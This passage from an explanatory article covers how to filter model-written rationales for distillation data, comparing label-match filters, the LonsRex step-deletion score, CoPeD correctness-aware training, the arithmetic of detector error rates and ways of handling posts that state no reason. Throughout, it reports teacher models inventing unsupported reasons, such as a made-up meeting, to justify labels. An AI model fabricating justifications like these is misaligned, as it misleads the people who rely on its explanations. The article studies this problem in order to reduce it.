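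Madiraju also found that models point out missing information more often when asked to supply it. On arithmetic problems, Gemma 4 E2B did so 86.7% of the time when asked for the missing information, but only 48.7% of the time when the question included it as an assertion. A checker might therefore do better, though this is untested, if it first answers "What kind of event does the post describe?" without seeing the reason. If it answers that the kind of event isn't given, the software can flag "meeting". Masking names and comparing the labels applies a similar principle to remembered facts about famous people.

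A sensible-looking prompt can also make results worse. Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B to mark each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. The trial used only one wording on one small model, so the result may not hold for separate decision fields in general, but it is a reason to test one before using it.

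### Keeping reasons whose labels are right

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and many projects use a much simpler filter for training data. Mihaila and colleagues needed example rationales to develop a method for explaining text classifiers. They kept a model-written rationale only if the model's label matched the human one, then removed incoherent ones after a light spot check. This left about 6,000 film-review sentences and 2,400 grammar examples.

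The filter removes rationales for wrong labels but can't detect invented rationales for correct ones, so it would have missed most of the flawed rationales in the study of the world's languages.

For silent posts, the effect of filtering out labels that disagree with the human coders' depends on what the coders were allowed to answer. If they could write "cannot determine", any invented topic will disagree with their label, and the filter works well. If they had to choose a topic, the filter can make the training data worse. Suppose the coders labeled 400 of 1,000 silent posts "work" and spread the rest over other topics, while the teacher labeled all 1,000 "work". The filter keeps the 400 matches, each with a made-up reason, and discards the other 600. The teacher and the coders agree on every remaining silent post, but a student trained on this data sees such posts only with the label "work".

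### Necessary steps and invented steps

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, looked inside rationales that had passed such a filter. They collected about 316,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated real or fake, and three large Qwen3 models wrote a rationale for each, often with more than ten steps. The team measured the contribution of a step by deleting it:

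contribution = log P(verdict | claim, full rationale) − log P(verdict | claim, rationale without the step)

In rationales with correct verdicts, an average of 42.85% of steps lowered the model's confidence in the verdict. Most of the others had almost no effect.

Their filter, LonsRex, favors rationales whose steps contribute a lot on average and marks down those with many negative steps. It also marks down rationales whose three best steps are enough by themselves, since the rest are then redundant. A further score favors lines of argument that recur in several rationales for the same claim and contribute to the verdict. The team trained small models on the 200,000 best rationales. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, averaged here over the four test sets.

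| Training data | Records | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LonsRex selection | 200,000 | 83.1 |
| Correct verdicts from the best single teacher | 202,000 | 78.8 |
| Correct verdicts from all three teachers | 598,000 | 75.8 |
| Verdicts without rationales | 316,000 | 58.3 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because the amount of data is nearly the same, and it shows a gain of about four points. Something probably went wrong in the last row's experiment, which seems to favor training on rationales, unlike the spacecraft study. On one test set, the model trained without rationales scored 40.5%, when answering "real" every time would have scored 66.7%.

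LonsRex improved verdicts, but its filter, which measures how useful each step is, could favor invented reasons over accurate ones in sparse texts. In the earlier made-up example, the topic "work" had a probability of 0.9 when the reason mentioned a meeting and 0.2 otherwise, so the invented meeting would score log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. The accurate remark that "Again" implies repetition would score about zero, because it fits any topic.

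Wang and colleagues' grading of the finished rationales has a similar problem. One of their three criteria, informativeness, gives a higher score for knowledge that goes beyond the claim. This is sensible for fact-checking, where the claim isn't evidence for itself, but when explaining a post it would reward a reason for adding information the post doesn't contain. A project that wants short reasons could still use the deletion test if a check against the source text has already removed unsupported steps.

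### Training on wrong rationales as well

Another approach keeps the bad rationales and uses them as examples of mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* describes a method called CoPeD, which trains a student model on two tasks. When a rationale is correct, the student learns to write the rationale, the words "the rationale is right", and then the answer. When a rationale is wrong, the prompt contains it and the words "the rationale is wrong", and the student learns to write a correct version. GPT-3.5 supplied both the correct and the wrong rationales, and "correct" again meant only that the final answer was right.

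CoPeD also gives each training example a weight that falls as this quantity rises:

rationale loss + answer loss + |rationale loss − answer loss|

A loss is high when the student predicts the text poorly. The expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example gets little weight if the student predicts either its rationale or its answer poorly.

With LLaMA 2 7B as the student, accuracy on held-out reasoning problems rose from 58.5% with standard training to 69.8%, and the average over five test sets rose from 44.3% to 52.9%. On the held-out problems, the two tasks alone gained 4.6 points and the weighting alone gained 2.4. Together they gained 11.3 points, 4.3 more than the sum of their separate gains. With Mistral 7B, the average rose from 53.6% to 61.2%, slightly below a rival method. In ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the student's rationale supported its own answer 81.2%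 of the time, up from 74.2%. The ratings did not cover whether the rationale added content that was not in the source.

When posts do not state a reason, the weights would reduce the influence of unusual invented reasons, which are hard to predict, but not of common ones. If the teacher attributes the tiredness in hundreds of posts to a hard day at work, the student soon predicts both the reason and the label easily, and those records get more weight. The correction task is more promising. An engineer could pair "frustrated after another failed meeting" with a version that does not name the event, and train the student to turn the first into the second. Someone would first have to identify the invented reasons, because checking whether the answer is right does not reveal them.

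### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 rationales, of which 1,000 are invented, and discards everything that a detector flags. The outcome depends on the detector's recall r (the share of invented rationales it flags) and its specificity s (the share of good ones it passes). If p is the share that was invented at the start, the share in the filtered data is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]

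With a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the detector removes 800 of the 1,000 invented rationales. It also discards 900 of the 9,000 good ones. Of the 8,300 rationales that remain, 200 (2.4%) are invented. The table also includes a much weaker detector and one with the error rates of Madiraju's largest judge.

| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Invented, kept | Good, discarded | Invented share after filtering |
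|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 200 | 900 | 2.4% |
| Weak | 55% | 55% | 450 | 4,050 | 8.3% |
| Largest judge | 29.3% | 98% | 707 | 180 | 7.4% |

Neither the weak detector nor the judge is much use as the only safeguard. The detector discards nearly half of the good rationales and hardly lowers the share of inventions. The judge misses more inventions but leaves a slightly cleaner set because it rarely discards a good rationale.

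Filtering also becomes less efficient as invented rationales get rarer. If only 300 of the 10,000 rationales are invented, the strong detector lowers their share from 3% to 0.7%, but it discards 970 good rationales to remove 240 invented ones.

The good rationales a detector discards are unlikely to be a random sample. If the detector checks for literal support, it will mostly discard those that infer sarcasm or other unstated meaning, so a student model trained on the rest may learn that "Well, that went great" is positive. Having people review the flagged rationales avoids this. With the strong detector, they would read 1,700 rationales, restore the 900 good ones and correct the 800 invented ones. If they made no mistakes, all 10,000 rationales would remain, with 2% invented.

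### The cost of discarding sparse texts

Dropping every text that does not support a label would keep invented labels for those texts out of the student model's training data without any detection step, but it would also remove the correct abstentions.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 records come from silent posts. The teacher correctly answered "cannot determine" for half of them and invented a topic for the other half. The table shows the training data a student would receive under five policies.

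| Policy | Silent posts with an invented topic | Silent posts with "cannot determine" | Invented share among silent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Use the strong detector | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Use the strong detector and require a quotation | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Drop all silent posts | 0 | 0 | No silent posts left |
| Replace invented topics with "cannot determine" | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |

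The third policy is far worse than the second, although it looks stricter. It requires a quotation in every record, and a correct abstention has no words to quote, so it deletes all the abstentions. It still keeps an invented topic that has only the word "that" quoted as evidence. Records marked "cannot determine" need an exemption from the rule and their own check, such as whether a second model also finds no topic.

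Dropping all silent posts gives perfectly clean training data, but a student trained on it may still invent more topics than one trained on the second policy's imperfect data. Every training example ends in a topic, so training makes topics more probable for any post and "cannot determine" less probable. The student will then be given silent posts again when it is used on real data.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that examples of abstention help. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions paired with the right answer where the model had access to it and with "unknown" where it did not. The F1 score for abstaining rose from 2.2, with an ordinary prompt and no training, to 43.9. It reached 46.4 on the same test when the training questions came from a different dataset, so the improvement carried over between datasets. They did not train a version without the "unknown" examples, so the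 trial does not isolate the effect of those examples. Joren and colleagues found with Mistral 7B that such examples don't always work.

The last policy in the table, replacing the invented topics, takes the most work, but only the silent posts need it. It corrects records instead of discarding them, as was done with the patient summaries. Reviewers who can't check all 2,000 silent posts can start with those the teacher gave a topic, because an invented topic adds a false label to the dataset, whereas a wrong "cannot determine" only leaves a post without one.
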